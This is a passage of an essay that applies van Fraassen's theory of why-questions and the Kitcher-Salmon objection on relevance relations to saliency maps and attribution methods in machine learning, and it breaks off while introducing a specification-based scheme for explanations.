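# Whether relevance constraints can limit what counts as an explanation in machine learning

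## Why-questions, relevance and attribution maps

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about what makes a true statement an explanation. For several decades the leading answer was the deductive-nomological model, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in 1948. On this model, to explain a fact is to deduce it from true premises, at least one of which is a law of nature. The model faced many counterexamples. Given the height of a flagpole, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, one can deduce the length of the pole's shadow, and that looks like an explanation. One can also validly deduce the height from the shadow, but hardly anyone thinks the shadow explains the height. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* surveys the repairs that followed, most of which appeal to causes, statistics or the unifying power of theories.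 Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, appealed instead to the situation of the person asking for the explanation.

Engineers can compute many true facts about a neural network, such as how its output would shift if one input changed a little, which internal units were active, and which training examples resembled the case at hand. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make such systems intelligible, offer selections of these facts as explanations. In *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024) compare this field with the older philosophical debate about explanation and find that similar ideas developed independently in each, including the importance of pragmatic factors, meaning roughly who asks and for what purpose. If pragmatic factors alone decide what counts as an explanation, any true fact about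 a network could explain any of its outputs to somebody. A relevance constraint would prevent this by excluding some kinds of reason regardless of what the questioner wants.

### Van Fraassen's theory of why-questions

Van Fraassen holds that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. A proposition or argument is therefore an explanation only in relation to such a question, just as a man is a son only in relation to a parent. So a theory of explanation has to be a theory of why-questions.

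He borrows his basic terms from the logic of questions. A direct answer gives just enough information to settle the question. If someone asks whether you can reach Victoria both by ferry and by plane, "you can reach it by both" is a direct answer, while "you can reach it by ferry" gives too little information. A presupposition of a question is anything that all its direct answers imply. For example, "Did you wear the black hat or the white one?" presupposes that you wore at least one of them.

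Why-questions need more structure, which van Fraassen introduces by asking why a certain electrical conductor is warped. The *topic* is that the conductor is warped. The *contrast class* is a set of alternatives, including the topic, in which only the topic is true. The questioner may wonder why this conductor warped and not that one, or why this one warped instead of keeping its shape. The *relevance relation* determines what sort of reason she wants. She may want the events that led up to the warping. If she already knows those, she may want the standing conditions, such as a magnetic field of a certain strength, that let the events have this effect. Or she may suppose that the warp serves some function in the power station and want to know what it is.

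His example of the blood isolates the relevance relation. If someone asks why the blood circulates through the body, "Because the heart pumps it through the arteries" and "to bring oxygen to every part of the body tissue" are both true answers. The topic is the same, and the contrast can be too (the blood might have stood still). The first answer suits someone who wants a mechanism, and the second suits someone who wants a function.

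A why-question $Q$ is a triple $\langle P_k, X, R\rangle$ of topic, contrast class and relevance relation. A proposition $A$ is relevant to $Q$ exactly when $A$ bears $R$ to the pair $(P_k, X)$. A direct answer has the form "$P_k$ in contrast to the rest of $X$ because $A$". Van Fraassen calls $A$ the *core* of the answer, since speakers usually shorten it to "because $A$".

Van Fraassen denies that this "because" contains a causal or counterfactual claim, though many philosophers expect one. The word, he writes, "signifies only that *A* is relevant, in this context, to this question". Suppose the milkman's clatter woke him and you ask why he got up at seven. If he takes you to want the events leading up to his getting out of bed, he will reply "because the milkman woke me". If, given the same facts, he takes you to want a motive, he will say that he had no real reason and mention the clatter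 without saying "because".

The truth conditions for a direct answer show how much this concedes. A direct answer is true exactly when the topic is true, the other members of the contrast class are false, and $A$ is true. None of these conditions connects $A$ to the topic, so the connection comes entirely from $R$, which the context supplies.

A why-question accordingly has three presuppositions:

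- its topic is true;
- nothing else in its contrast class is true;
- at least one proposition that bears the relevance relation to the topic and contrast class is true.

Van Fraassen groups the first two as the *central presupposition*. It makes no sense to ask why Peter rather than Paul has a disease if both of them have it. But people ask questions without knowing whether every presupposition holds, so he distinguishes whether a question has a true answer from whether it *arises* in a context. Whether it arises depends on the background knowledge $K$, the theory and factual information that the questioner and audience accept. A question arises when $K$ implies the central presupposition and does not imply the denial of any presupposition. $K$ may well leave open which of the relevant propositions is true, which is usually why people ask.

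Judging an answer also depends on $K$. Van Fraassen evaluates an answer by how probable $K$ makes its core, how far the core favours the topic over its rivals in the contrast class, and how the answer compares with others that might be given. We already know that the topic is true, so its probability given everything we know is 1 and no answer could raise it. For the second criterion, the judge therefore has to set that knowledge aside and use only a selected part of $K$, and van Fraassen admits that he can say little about how to select it. He has "rather less confidence" in his account of how to evaluate answers than in his account of questions.

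For van Fraassen, whether an answer is relevant is settled before anyone assesses whether it is good. If someone asks for the events leading up to the warping, human error and moisture in the switches are relevant, and van Fraassen adds that spells cast by witches are too. Two statements can also differ in relevance even when physics guarantees that they are either both true or both false. The right reply to a question about a sample of sodium may be that the material has a certain atomic structure. Given atomic theory, that statement is equivalent to one about the material's characteristic spectrum, because no other structure produces that spectrum. Yet the statement about the spectrum would not answer the question. To accommodate this example, van Fraassen gives up a standard assumption of formal semantics, that propositions true in exactly the same possible worlds are the same proposition.

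Van Fraassen does not give a general description of the relevance relation $R$. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) repeats the common complaint that he points to context and a handful of examples without characterising the relation. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon made a harsher criticism in 1987, arguing that if $R$ is unrestricted, any truth can explain any other.

### From classifier to saliency map

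A digital image is a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel, or three if the image is in colour. An image classifier is a function that takes those numbers and computes a score for each class in a fixed list. It does this through layers of simple arithmetic, mostly weighted sums and steps that replace negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights, over many labelled examples, until the correct label usually gets the highest score.

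Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with a network of this kind that they had trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Write $S_c(I)$ for the score that the network computes for class $c$ on image $I$. A last step, the softmax, converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{k} \exp S_k}$$

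The network's top label was wrong on 39.7% of the validation images, a respectable figure for a single network in 2013.

The *gradient* measures how sensitive a score is to each input. Imagine a classifier with only two pixels, $x$ and $y$, whose score for "dog" is $3x + 0.5y$. Raise $x$ by 0.01 and the score goes up by 0.03; raise $y$ by the same amount and it goes up by 0.005. The rates 3 and 0.5 are the partial derivatives of the score, and the list of them is the gradient. Here the gradient is the same for every image. In a deep network it is not, because the score bends as the pixels change, but close to a particular image $I_0$ a straight-line approximation holds:

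$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Backpropagation, the procedure used during training to calculate how to adjust the weights, computes $w$ in a single backward pass. Here it keeps the weights fixed and takes derivatives with respect to the pixels.

To turn $w$ into a saliency map, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each entry, kept the largest of the three values where a pixel had three colour channels, and arranged the results in the grid of the original image. The brightest pixels in the map are those where a small change would move the class score most. Saliency mapping is one of several attribution methods, which give every input feature a score for its part in a model's output. Later methods compute that score quite differently.

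The paper then says that one can expect such pixels to correspond to the location of the object. This is a reasonable guess, and the researchers used the maps to locate objects in a public competition. Their method failed on 46.4% of the test images, with five guesses allowed for each. The winner failed on 29.9%, but unlike their method it had been trained on object locations. So the bright pixels do tend to fall on the object. It is less clear how much of the success is due to the maps, because the method used only the most and least salient pixels as seeds, and a colour-segmentation program filled in the outline. A map can also help locate a dog without showing why the network output "dog".

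### "Why did the network output 'dog'?"

In van Fraassen's form, the topic of the question is that the network output "dog" for this image. The contrast class might be all 1,000 labels, or only "dog" and "wolf". *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), which sets out van Fraassen's question form for AI researchers, notes that people often leave the contrast implicit. The central presupposition holds, because anyone can read the label off the screen and the network outputs only one top label at a time. The question therefore arises, but the relevance relation $R$ is still open.

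The core of the answer a saliency map offers is a long list of statements of the form "the derivative of the dog score at this pixel has absolute value 0.004", all true up to rounding error. If $R$ is the relation "is a pixel-by-pixel measure of how much a tiny change would move the score", the map is relevant by definition, because that $R$ simply describes the map. Somebody who asks why the network output "dog" more likely wants to know which part of the picture the network relied on, or what would have made it output something else. The claim that the derivatives bear on either question needs a separate argument.

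The argument could fail in several places, one of which the toy classifier shows. For the image $x = 0$, $y = 10$, the score is 5 and all of it comes from $y$, yet the gradient is six times as large for $x$ as for $y$. So "Which input contributed most to this score?" and "Which input is the score most sensitive to?" have different true answers, even in a model this simple.

A second gap is that the question was about the label, but the gradient measures how quickly the score behind the label changes. Almost any image labelled "dog" is well inside the region where the network outputs "dog", so a tiny change to one pixel doesn't change the label.

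The choice of that number also smuggles in a contrast class. In a companion technique, which generates an image that maximises the output for a class, Simonyan and colleagues used the raw score $S_c$ and avoided the probability $P_c$, on the ground that one can raise a class's probability merely by pushing down the scores of the others. Their saliency maps use the raw score too. The calculus bears out that the two come apart. The gradient of the probability is

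$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial I} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial I}\right)$$

so it compares the dog score with a weighted average over all the classes. Suppose the network divides nearly all its probability between "dog" and "wolf", and brightening a certain pixel raises both scores equally. That pixel is bright in a map of the raw score and almost black in a map of the probability. Both maps are correct. The one based on probabilities is closer to an answer to "why dog rather than the other classes?", and a user who sees only a finished picture has no way of telling which of them it is.

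Four years before the Oxford paper, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed using the gradient of a class probability as an "explanation vector". They kept the sign of each entry, which shows whether raising a feature would raise or lower the probability. A saliency map loses this information by taking absolute values. They also acknowledged a case that the method handles badly. Suppose three clusters of points lie in a row, and the middle one belongs to a different class from its neighbours. Only horizontal position matters for the classification. But the probability of the middle class peaks at the centre of its cluster, where the slope is zero in every direction, so the explanation vector for the most typical member of the class is all zeros. The researchers suggested using second derivatives, which do pick out the horizontal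 direction, but conceded that this also fails where the probability is flat.

In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish definitions of an *irrelevant* feature that people tend to conflate. A feature may have a zero derivative at one point, make no difference to the function anywhere in a neighbourhood of that point, or make no difference anywhere at all. For smooth functions, each condition follows from the next, but not the reverse. The horizontal position in the three-cluster example meets only the weakest condition. Their view of the wider field is close to van Fraassen's, in that they take different notions of relevance to answer different scientific questions, not to be rival estimates of one underlying quantity. They do not try to single out a correct notion, but they think a method is open to criticism when it targets one notion and its users draw conclusions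 about another.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

The candidate answers so far have all been about the network, but people who ask for explanations in machine learning often want to learn about the tumour, the molecule or the loan applicant. Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, observes that talk of a "black box" may refer to details of the model itself or of its outcomes. "Why did the model classify this compound as mutagenic?" and "Why is this compound mutagenic?" are different why-questions because, in van Fraassen's terms, they have different topics. The first arises even when the model is wrong and the compound is harmless.

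Baehrens and colleagues write that local gradients "explain the model, which in turn may or may not capture the true ...". When they added outliers to a small artificial data set, the outliers distorted the model, and the explanation vectors near them changed accordingly. On their account, this is the right behaviour because the model is wrong there.

Their main application shows that drawing conclusions about chemistry from a classifier's gradients takes outside evidence. They trained a classifier to predict which chemical compounds cause mutations, and looked at the gradients for epoxides, a chemical group that tends to make molecules mutagenic. The gradient was positive for most compounds containing an epoxide, as a chemist would expect, but almost always slightly below zero for steroids containing one. Alone, this result describes only the classifier. The researchers could relate it to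 steroids because toxicologists had shown by experiment in 1983 that steroids are immune to this effect. The gradients also suggested a similar immunity to a second group, the aliphatic nitrosamines, which to the researchers' knowledge nobody in the pharmaceutical literature had discussed. This is a hypothesis about chemistry that more gradients from the same classifier could not confirm.

Raskutti and colleagues state conditions under which, for one pair of notions of relevance, it would be safe to infer what is relevant in the world from what is relevant to a model. If the outcome is an exact function of the features, the function is sufficiently regular, and no feature is determined by the others, then the features on which the function does not depend are exactly those that carry no additional information about the outcome. Real data seldom meet these conditions, because labels contain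 errors and features overlap. If two measurements always agree, neither adds information to the other, yet a trained model may rely entirely on one of them. The theorem also concerns the function that generates the outcomes, which a trained network at best approximates.

This makes the 2013 expectation that bright pixels would match the object's location seem odd, because the gradient is a fact about the network, not about where the dog is in the photograph. If the bright pixels miss the dog, the map may explain the network poorly, or it may accurately show that the network learned to recognise lawns instead of dogs.

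## Kennedy's death and the stars: the objection that anything can explain anything

In *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987), Kitcher and Salmon largely accepted topic, contrast class and relevance relation as a description of how people ask for explanations. They objected that van Fraassen's definitions place no condition on the relevance relation $R$, and they set out to show how much would then count as an explanation.

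### Building a question to fit an answer

Kitcher gives a very short version of the argument in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*. He uses only letters, but any two true statements will do. Let $A$ be the statement that the Danube flows into the Black Sea, and let the topic $P_k$ be that a certain network gave the output "dog" for a certain photograph.

1. Let the contrast class $X$ contain only $P_k$ and its negation. The network did output "dog", so $P_k$ is the only true member.
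2. Let $R$ hold between $A$ and the pair $(P_k, X)$, and between nothing else. In symbols, $R = \{\langle A, \langle P_k, X\rangle\rangle\}$.
3. $A$ is true and bears $R$ to the topic and contrast class, so the question $\langle P_k, X, R\rangle$ has a true answer.
4. The background knowledge $K$ includes the fact that the network output "dog". Unless $K$ also contains some mistake that rules out $A$, the question arises.
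5. Nothing except $A$ bears $R$ to the topic, so the question has exactly one direct answer: the network output "dog" because the Danube flows into the Black Sea.

The construction requires only that $A$ be true. In logic, a relation is a set of pairs, and a set with only one pair still counts. A critic cannot object that the river had nothing to do with the output, since for van Fraassen "because" signals only that $A$ bears $R$ to the topic, and here it does.

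Van Fraassen's theory does not exclude such a question on the ground that nobody would ask it. Late in his chapter, he remarks that a relevance relation derives from a request for facts of a certain sort, such as facts about atomic structure or a person's medical history. A relation made of one arbitrary pair matches no sort of fact that anyone wants. But he makes the remark while discussing semantics and never turns it into a condition on $R$. Such a condition would not exclude Kitcher and Salmon's main example anyway, because people really make the request in that example.

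### The horoscope

Their topic is that John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963. The contrast class lists the other days of that year, plus the possibility that he survived the year. $R$ is astral influence. According to Hardcastle's *A Problem-Solving Account of Scientific Explanation*, they specify it as a set of pairs, each matching a description of the stars and planets at a person's birth with a proposition about that person's fate. The core of the answer is a true description of the sky when Kennedy was born.

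This $A$ is ordinary astronomy, and nothing is wrong with it. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, quote Kitcher and Salmon's view that anyone who accepts twentieth-century science should reject the question because, as far as we now know, "astral influence is not a relevance relation". Kitcher and Salmon think van Fraassen has no rule for rejecting it.

Whether he has one depends on how one reads $R$. If the questioner wants to know which positions of the planets *affected* Kennedy's fate, present-day science implies that none did. $K$ then implies that no true proposition bears $R$ to the topic, so by van Fraassen's definition the question does not arise. But Kitcher and Salmon's $R$ is only a set of pairs, and what belongs to it does not depend on whether planets affect anybody. On that reading the question does arise, because the planets were in some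 position when Kennedy was born and $K$ therefore implies that there is a true answer. So the objection needs relations that are bare sets of pairs, and van Fraassen's definitions allow them.

According to Hardcastle, Kitcher and Salmon's repair adds to every why-question the further presupposition that $R$ is a relevance relation. This is less circular than it sounds, because they think the main job of a theory of explanation is to say which relations qualify. They leave open whether one small set of relations serves every science at all times (uniformitarianism) or the set changes with the science and its stage of development (relativism), but on both views some relations never qualify.

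Van Fraassen could not simply accept the repair. His constructive empiricism holds that science aims at theories that are right about everything observable, and that a scientist can accept a theory without believing its claims about what cannot be observed. If relevance were objective, two theories could agree on every observation and still differ in whether they explain it. Scientists would then have a reason, independent of observation, to believe one theory over the other. Kitcher and Salmon therefore argue that he can either accept an "anything goes" theory of explanation or admit that theories can have an objective virtue beyond fitting the phenomena. Salmon was content with the second option, and in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)* he defends an "ontic" conception, on which to explain an event is to fit it into patterns that exist in the objective world.

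### Do the rules for judging answers help?

Van Fraassen counts even witches' spells as relevant to some questions because he leaves the evaluation of answers to a later step. Perhaps that step can rule out the horoscope too. His rules for evaluating answers are therefore the next thing to examine, though he warns that he does not intend them to solve the traditional problems of explanation.

His rule about the probability of the core does no work here, since any almanac will confirm where the planets were.

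*Favouring* is more promising. An answer is judged by how far it singles out the topic from its rivals, which it can do even while making the topic less probable. Suppose there are 1,000 alternatives, $E_1$ to $E_{1000}$, with $E_1$ as the topic. Before the answer, ten of them are the most probable, and the other 990 share the remaining probability.

| | Probability before the answer | Probability after the answer |
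|---|---|---|
| $E_1$ (the topic) | 0.099 | 0.090 |
| Each of $E_2$ to $E_{10}$ | 0.099 | about 0.0009 |
| Each of $E_{11}$ to $E_{1000}$ | about 0.00001 | about 0.0009 |

$E_1$ began as probable as each of its nine rivals and ends about 99 times as probable as any of them, although its own probability has dropped. Van Fraassen uses a case of this pattern to make sense of explanations that lower the probability of what they explain. But lowering that probability is not enough to make something an explanation. He cites Nancy Cartwright's example of a poison ivy plant: if someone asks why it is alive, "it was sprayed with defoliant" is statistically relevant but does not favour the plant's being alive.

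Cartwright also gave an example in which the favouring doesn't show in the overall figures. In her invented population, heart disease is as common among smokers as among people in general. But among people who exercise, 1 in 6 smokers has it, compared with 1 in 8 of all exercisers. Among people who don't exercise, all the smokers have it, compared with three-quarters of all non-exercisers. Van Fraassen counts "because Tom smokes" as favouring Tom's heart disease, since smokers have a higher rate of it in both groups.

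He offers no formula for favouring, but he suggests that the topic's lowest odds against any rival should go up and the number of rivals at those odds should go down. In the table, the lowest odds rise from 1 to about 99, but the number of rivals at the lowest odds also rises, from 9 to 999, so a judge has to decide how much that second increase matters.

The horoscope does badly under any version of the rule. The judge here uses only a selected part of $K$, which van Fraassen writes as $K(Q)$ and which leaves out the date of Kennedy's death. Suppose that, given $K(Q)$, Kennedy has a 1% chance of dying in 1963, spread evenly over the year, or about 0.00003 for each day. Learning Jupiter's position at his birth doesn't change any of these probabilities.

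Van Fraassen also compares an answer with its competitors, and counts it as worse if one of them *screens it off*. Suppose a university admits women at a lower rate than men, but only because more women apply to departments that reject most applicants; within each department the rates are about equal. Two possible answers to why Janet was not admitted are that she is a woman and that she applied to the history department. Once we know she applied to history, her sex makes no further difference to her chances, so the second answer screens off the first and is more telling.

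Van Fraassen's rules don't let us fault the horoscope for being screened off by the bullet, because they compare an answer only with other answers to the *same* question. He points out that if somebody asks for the mechanical events leading up to a death, a mechanical answer is no worse for being screened off by another kind of information. By the same reasoning, an astral answer is no worse for being screened off by a fact about a rifle. In the Danube case, there is no competing answer.

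So the rules leave the horoscope relevant but feeble, and van Fraassen might have settled for that. Kitcher and Salmon close this exit with a stronger construction, which Hardcastle sets out. Let $R$ now be logical entailment, and let the core of the answer be

$$B = A \land (A \rightarrow P_k) \land \lnot Z$$

where $Z$ says that some other member of the contrast class is true. In the Kennedy case, $B$ says that the planets stood in a certain position at his birth; that if they stood so, he died on 22 November 1963; and that he neither died on another day of that year nor survived it. The arrow is the logician's conditional, which is true whenever its second half is true, however little the first half has to do with it.

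$K$ includes the date of Kennedy's death, so it makes $B$ certain. $B$ entails the topic and excludes the alternatives, so it gets the highest possible score for favouring. No other answer can be better, because the probability of the topic given $B$ is already 1. $B$ therefore screens off every other answer, and none can screen off $B$ without being screened off in return. Kitcher and Salmon call this a perfect answer, and we can construct one for any true $A$ and any true topic.

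The construction works because van Fraassen's rules draw on different bodies of knowledge. For the probability of the core, the judge uses all of $K$, including the date, which makes the conditional certain. For favouring, the judge sets the date aside and credits the same conditional with implying it. Van Fraassen saw a danger of this kind and warns in a note that the topic and all its consequences must stay out of the background assumptions, or the account becomes trivial. "If the planets stood so, Kennedy died on 22 November" is a consequence of the topic, but Kitcher and Salmon put it in the answer, where no rule forbids it.

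Hardcastle's statement of the Kennedy version has a small flaw. If $K(Q)$ includes the fact that Kennedy was alive on New Year's Eve 1962, the clause that excludes the other outcomes determines the date by itself, and the premise about the planets is unnecessary. Dropping the clause solves the problem. The premise about the planets and the conditional then entail the date together, though neither does so alone, and the other dates are still excluded because a person dies on only one day.

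The stronger construction proves slightly less than its name suggests, since the planets are only one part of the perfect answer. A defender could also block it by forbidding answers that use consequences of the topic. But the plain horoscope would still count as a relevant answer, though a poorly rated one.

Hardcastle thinks the trouble with the Kennedy example is a lack of surprise rather than a lack of relevance. In his account, to explain is to solve a problem whose solution comes as a surprise. He relies on experiments in which Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe had people rate every fifteen seconds how close they felt to solving a problem. The ratings rose gradually for algebra, but for puzzles that need insight they stayed low until seconds before the solution. The Kennedy question involves no search, because Kitcher and Salmon give the answer when they define $R$. This is a fair point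 about their example, but requiring surprise excludes very little. An astrologer who studies planetary tables for an hour before suddenly seeing a pattern would meet the requirement. Hardcastle accepts this kind of consequence and allows that discredited theories can explain.

### The tower and the shadow

Van Fraassen regards the freedom of $R$ as a strength and opens his chapter with a story to show it. A guest at a French country house complains that the shadow of a tower reaches the terrace at teatime. His host, the Chevalier, replies that he built the tower in 1930 where an ancestor had greeted Marie Antoinette, and made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 that year. Given the height, the sun and the straight path of light, the shadow has to be that long. That night a housemaid gives the guest a different explanation. She says the tower stands where the Chevalier killed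 a maid he had loved. He had vowed that at sunset its shadow would always reach the terrace where he first declared himself to her, so he built it high enough to do that.

In the maid's version, the length of the shadow explains the height of the tower, but hardly anyone will accept that the length of a flagpole's shadow explains the flagpole's height. Van Fraassen concludes that a change of context can reverse the direction of an explanation.

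Kitcher accepts the maid's answer but denies that it bears on the flagpole problem. He uses Peter Railton's idea of an *ideal explanatory text*, a complete derivation of the fact to be explained, with all its laws and conditions. Nobody recites such a text in practice, but an everyday answer explains to the extent that it gives information about it. For the tower, the ideal text would start from the Chevalier's plans and go on to his success in carrying them out and the stability of the building. Mentioning the shadow gives information about this text because the Chevalier had the shadow in mind. But the story doesn't explain why no ideal text derives the height from the shadow, the elevation of the sun and the laws of optics alone, which is what we wanted to know.

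Kitcher then tries a substantive restriction. He defines a relation $R^*$ that holds only if the answer entails the topic and the falsity of its rivals, and contains a general law without which the derivation would fail. This is Hempel's deductive-nomological model in van Fraassen's notation. $R^*$ excludes both the Danube and Kitcher and Salmon's perfect answer, because neither contains a law. But the derivation of a flagpole's height from its shadow depends on a law, so $R^*$ allows it. A constraint on relevance can therefore exclude some answers and still admit the counterexample that defeated Hempel's model.

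In *The Pragmatics of explanation*, Cani (2016) defends van Fraassen but concedes that he did not solve the asymmetry problem as it appeared in the debate over Hempel. Cani thinks van Fraassen reinterpreted the problem. He also notes that the Chevalier and the maid both give causal answers, since in her version the Chevalier's intention brings about the tower's height. This helps the critics more than Cani allows, because if both answers cite causes, the story shows people picking different causes in different contexts, not a relevance relation that runs against the causal order.

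### Letting accepted science decide

Van Fraassen's defenders reply that Kitcher and Salmon overlooked a restriction he had stated explicitly. Alan Richardson made the point in a talk in 1992, and Lloyd and Anderson took it up the following year. Earlier in his book, van Fraassen writes that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant", and that the choice among scientifically relevant factors depends on context. Accepted science therefore limits the candidates before the questioner's interests narrow them further. Astrology is not accepted science, so the horoscope is never a candidate. Lloyd and Anderson observe that Kitcher and Salmon quote the passage but apply it only to judging answers, which is pointless when everyone agrees that the question should be rejected.

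Lloyd and Anderson illustrate the rule with a study of smoking and lung cancer. Bill asks why one subject in a group developed the disease, and wants an answer based on the subjects' smoking histories. Jane accepts a medical theory in which smoking matters, and answers that this subject smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick is convinced that smoking is irrelevant. If his conviction comes from a tarot reader, he may not reject the question and can say only that he doesn't know the answer. He may reject it if he has good grounds for a scientific theory in which smoking history makes no difference.

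The reply fits awkwardly with the rest of van Fraassen's theory. If only scientifically relevant factors are relevant, the witches' spells should never have been on the list of relevant events. His formal definitions also don't restrict relevance to scientific factors. Cani argues that the Kennedy question cannot arise today because $K$ contains no astrological theory. For that to follow from van Fraassen's definition, though, $K$ would have to imply that no relevant proposition is true, and $K$ can lack a theory without implying that. Lloyd and Anderson more carefully allow that a question may arise and still not deserve a direct answer when someone means it as a request for scientific explanation. That makes the two-level rule an addition to the formal theory, though van Fraassen's own words support it.

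With the addition, the Danube and horoscope examples both fail as explanations. The flagpole example does not obviously fail, because optics relates height, shadow and the sun's elevation in a single equation, and nothing in the equation shows that any one of them explains the others.

The harder objection concerns what makes a relation scientifically relevant. If relevance depends on the facts, it is objective, and van Fraassen has accepted what he wanted to avoid. But if it depends on what a community accepts, a community of astrologers may explain deaths by the stars. Lloyd and Anderson choose acceptance. They argue that we can find out which relations are objective only through the theories we accept, and that an ideal text nobody can read offers no extra guidance. On their view, someone with no scientific grounds for excluding astral influence ought not to reject the Kennedy question.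 Cani agrees that the relation is admissible where people accept astrology as a valid theory.

This concedes a lot, because under van Fraassen's truth conditions "he died that day because the planets stood so" is true, not just acceptable to astrologers. Kennedy did die that day, and the planets were in those positions. A modern astronomer can therefore refuse to ask the astrologers' question but cannot call their answer false.

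As an empiricist, van Fraassen can still criticise the astrologers for accepting a theory that is wrong about observable events, because it predicts when people will die and the predictions fail. This criticism needs no doctrine of objective relevance, and it applies to most of the cases that make the concession look alarming. The remaining cases are pairs of theories that agree on every observation but list different factors as relevant. Kitcher and Salmon would say that at most one theory in each pair explains correctly, while van Fraassen denies that there is a correct answer. Lloyd and Anderson conclude that no study of how scientists explain things could settle this disagreement, because both sides would accept and reject the same requests for explanation.

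Their conclusion is plausible for a field with well-established theory. Where accepted theory doesn't address a factor, the two-level rule leads to Dick's response, "I don't know", and excludes nothing. The rule's use in machine learning therefore depends on how much established theory the field has, which is a separate question.

### Restricting "because" to causes

Jacqueline Harding, Tobias Gerstenberg and Thomas Icard take the option that van Fraassen wanted to avoid. In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, they keep his idea that explanations are answers people give one another, but they put a condition into the meaning of "because":

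$$[\![\,E \text{ because } C\,]\!] = \{(\mathcal{M}, u) : C \text{ is an actual cause of } E \text{ in } (\mathcal{M}, u)\}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is a causal model, made up of variables and functions that specify how each variable depends on others, and $u$ fixes the outside conditions. The formula denotes the set of situations that the listener thinks possible and in which the statement is true.

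On the simplest test, $C$ is an actual cause of $E$ if $E$ would not have happened without $C$. This test fails when there are two sufficient causes. Suppose Alice got a tan in Rome and also went to a tanning salon. She would still be tanned if she had done only one of these, so the test counts neither as a cause. Most definitions therefore count $C$ as a cause if it would have made the difference in some other circumstances, for example if Alice had never gone to Rome. Harding and colleagues accept any definition that counts both causes in such cases.

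The horoscope fails this condition, whatever anyone wants to know, because Kennedy would have died on the same day if the planets had stood elsewhere at his birth and everything else had been the same. The shadow of a flagpole also fails, because changing the shadow by moving the light does not change the pole. The Chevalier's intention meets the condition. A single condition therefore stops the shadow from explaining the flagpole and still lets the intention explain the tower, which $R^*$ could not do.

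Context still matters, because an event has many causes. Van Fraassen borrowed an example from Norwood Russell Hanson about a fatal road accident. A physician attributes the death to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defect in the brakes and a civic planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen took this as evidence that relevance varies with context. Harding and colleagues think that all four speakers cite parts of one causal model and that each picks the part their audience can use. If the physician had witnessed the crash and a court asked her whether the driver was distracted, she would be wrong to answer with internal injuries, whatever her profession.

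They measure how good an explanation is by how much it improves the listener's expected payoff in the decisions he faces. In one of their examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and Bob, who lives in a thatched house nearby, asks why. He considers four possibilities equally likely: that the thatch alone was responsible, that the drought alone was, that both were needed, or that either would have been enough. Replacing his roof has a payoff of 0. Keeping it has a payoff of 1 if thatch plays no part in fires and −1 otherwise. Both were in fact needed, so Alice can truthfully answer with either one.

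"Because of the thatch" rules out the possibility that the drought acted alone, and Bob's expected payoff from keeping his roof becomes −1. "Because of the drought" rules out the possibility that the thatch acted alone, and the expected payoff becomes −1/3. Both answers rule out the same number of possibilities, but the thatch answer is more useful. In the model, listeners choose better options more often but don't always choose the best one. If the rationality parameter is 1 and Bob takes Alice's words literally, he replaces the roof with probability 0.73 after hearing about the thatch, 0.58 after hearing about the drought, and 0.62 after hearing no answer. The drought answer, though true, would therefore make him slightly more likely to keep a dangerous roof. A perfectly rational Bob would replace the roof in all three cases, so the thatch answer is more useful here only because Bob sometimes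 chooses the worse option.

Harding and colleagues also argue that van Fraassen's own rules for comparing answers give strange results. Preferring the more probable core means preferring the more expected cause, but in experiments, people tend to cite the less expected one when an outcome needs several causes together. Screening off always favours the latest event in a causal chain, though in some experiments people preferred earlier ones.

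They suggest that a follower of van Fraassen could adopt their restriction, but the follower would have to give up van Fraassen's view that "because" contains no causal claim. The restriction also fits poorly with his example of why blood circulates. "To bring oxygen to the tissues" names an effect of circulation, so it would have to be recast as a claim about how circulation evolved before it could count as an explanation. Harding and colleagues say only that the relations behind "because" are typically causal. Salmon reports a similar difference between himself and Railton, who was more willing to accept explanations that cite no causes.

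The restriction does not distinguish between causes. Kennedy's parents' marriage and the oxygen in the air over Dallas were both causes of his death. They are ruled out as explanations because they are useless to almost everyone who asks, but either could be the best available answer for a listener with strange enough aims. Harding and colleagues accept that the best explanation for listeners with "weird" interests may lack the usual virtues.

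For an image classifier, the causal condition excludes the Danube but admits nearly every pixel in the photograph. Changing one pixel seldom changes the label. But on the looser definitions of cause, which allow any setting of the surrounding circumstances, a pixel counts as a cause if changing it would change the label under some other setting of the remaining pixels. Most pixels probably have such a setting, for example one that puts the image right on the border between "dog" and "wolf". The condition gives no way to rank these pixels, so any ranking has to come from what the questioner wants to know.

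## Letting the questioner fix relevance: specifications and contrasts

If a ranking of pixels has to come from what the questioner wants to know, an engineer could ask her. She could describe the kind of answer she would accept, or name the output she had expected, such as "cat" when the network output "dog". Researchers in explainable AI have tried both. In van Fraassen's terms, the description supplies the relevance relation, and the expected output the contrast class.

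### Asking the user for a specification

Designers of explainable AI usually choose the form of an explanation themselves, and they tend to pick a linear model or a decision tree. Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, proposed that the designer instead find out what kind of explanation the user wants and write it down as a specification. The designer then either builds a program that produces such explanations or shows that this can't be done, because the information is missing or the computation is too hard.

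The scheme has three parts:

- $N$ is the black box, a trained model that turns an input into an output.
- $R$ is the user's relevance relation, her notion of what an explanation looks like.
- $E$ is the explainer, a program that takes $N$ and an input and produces an explanation of the kind $R$ describes.

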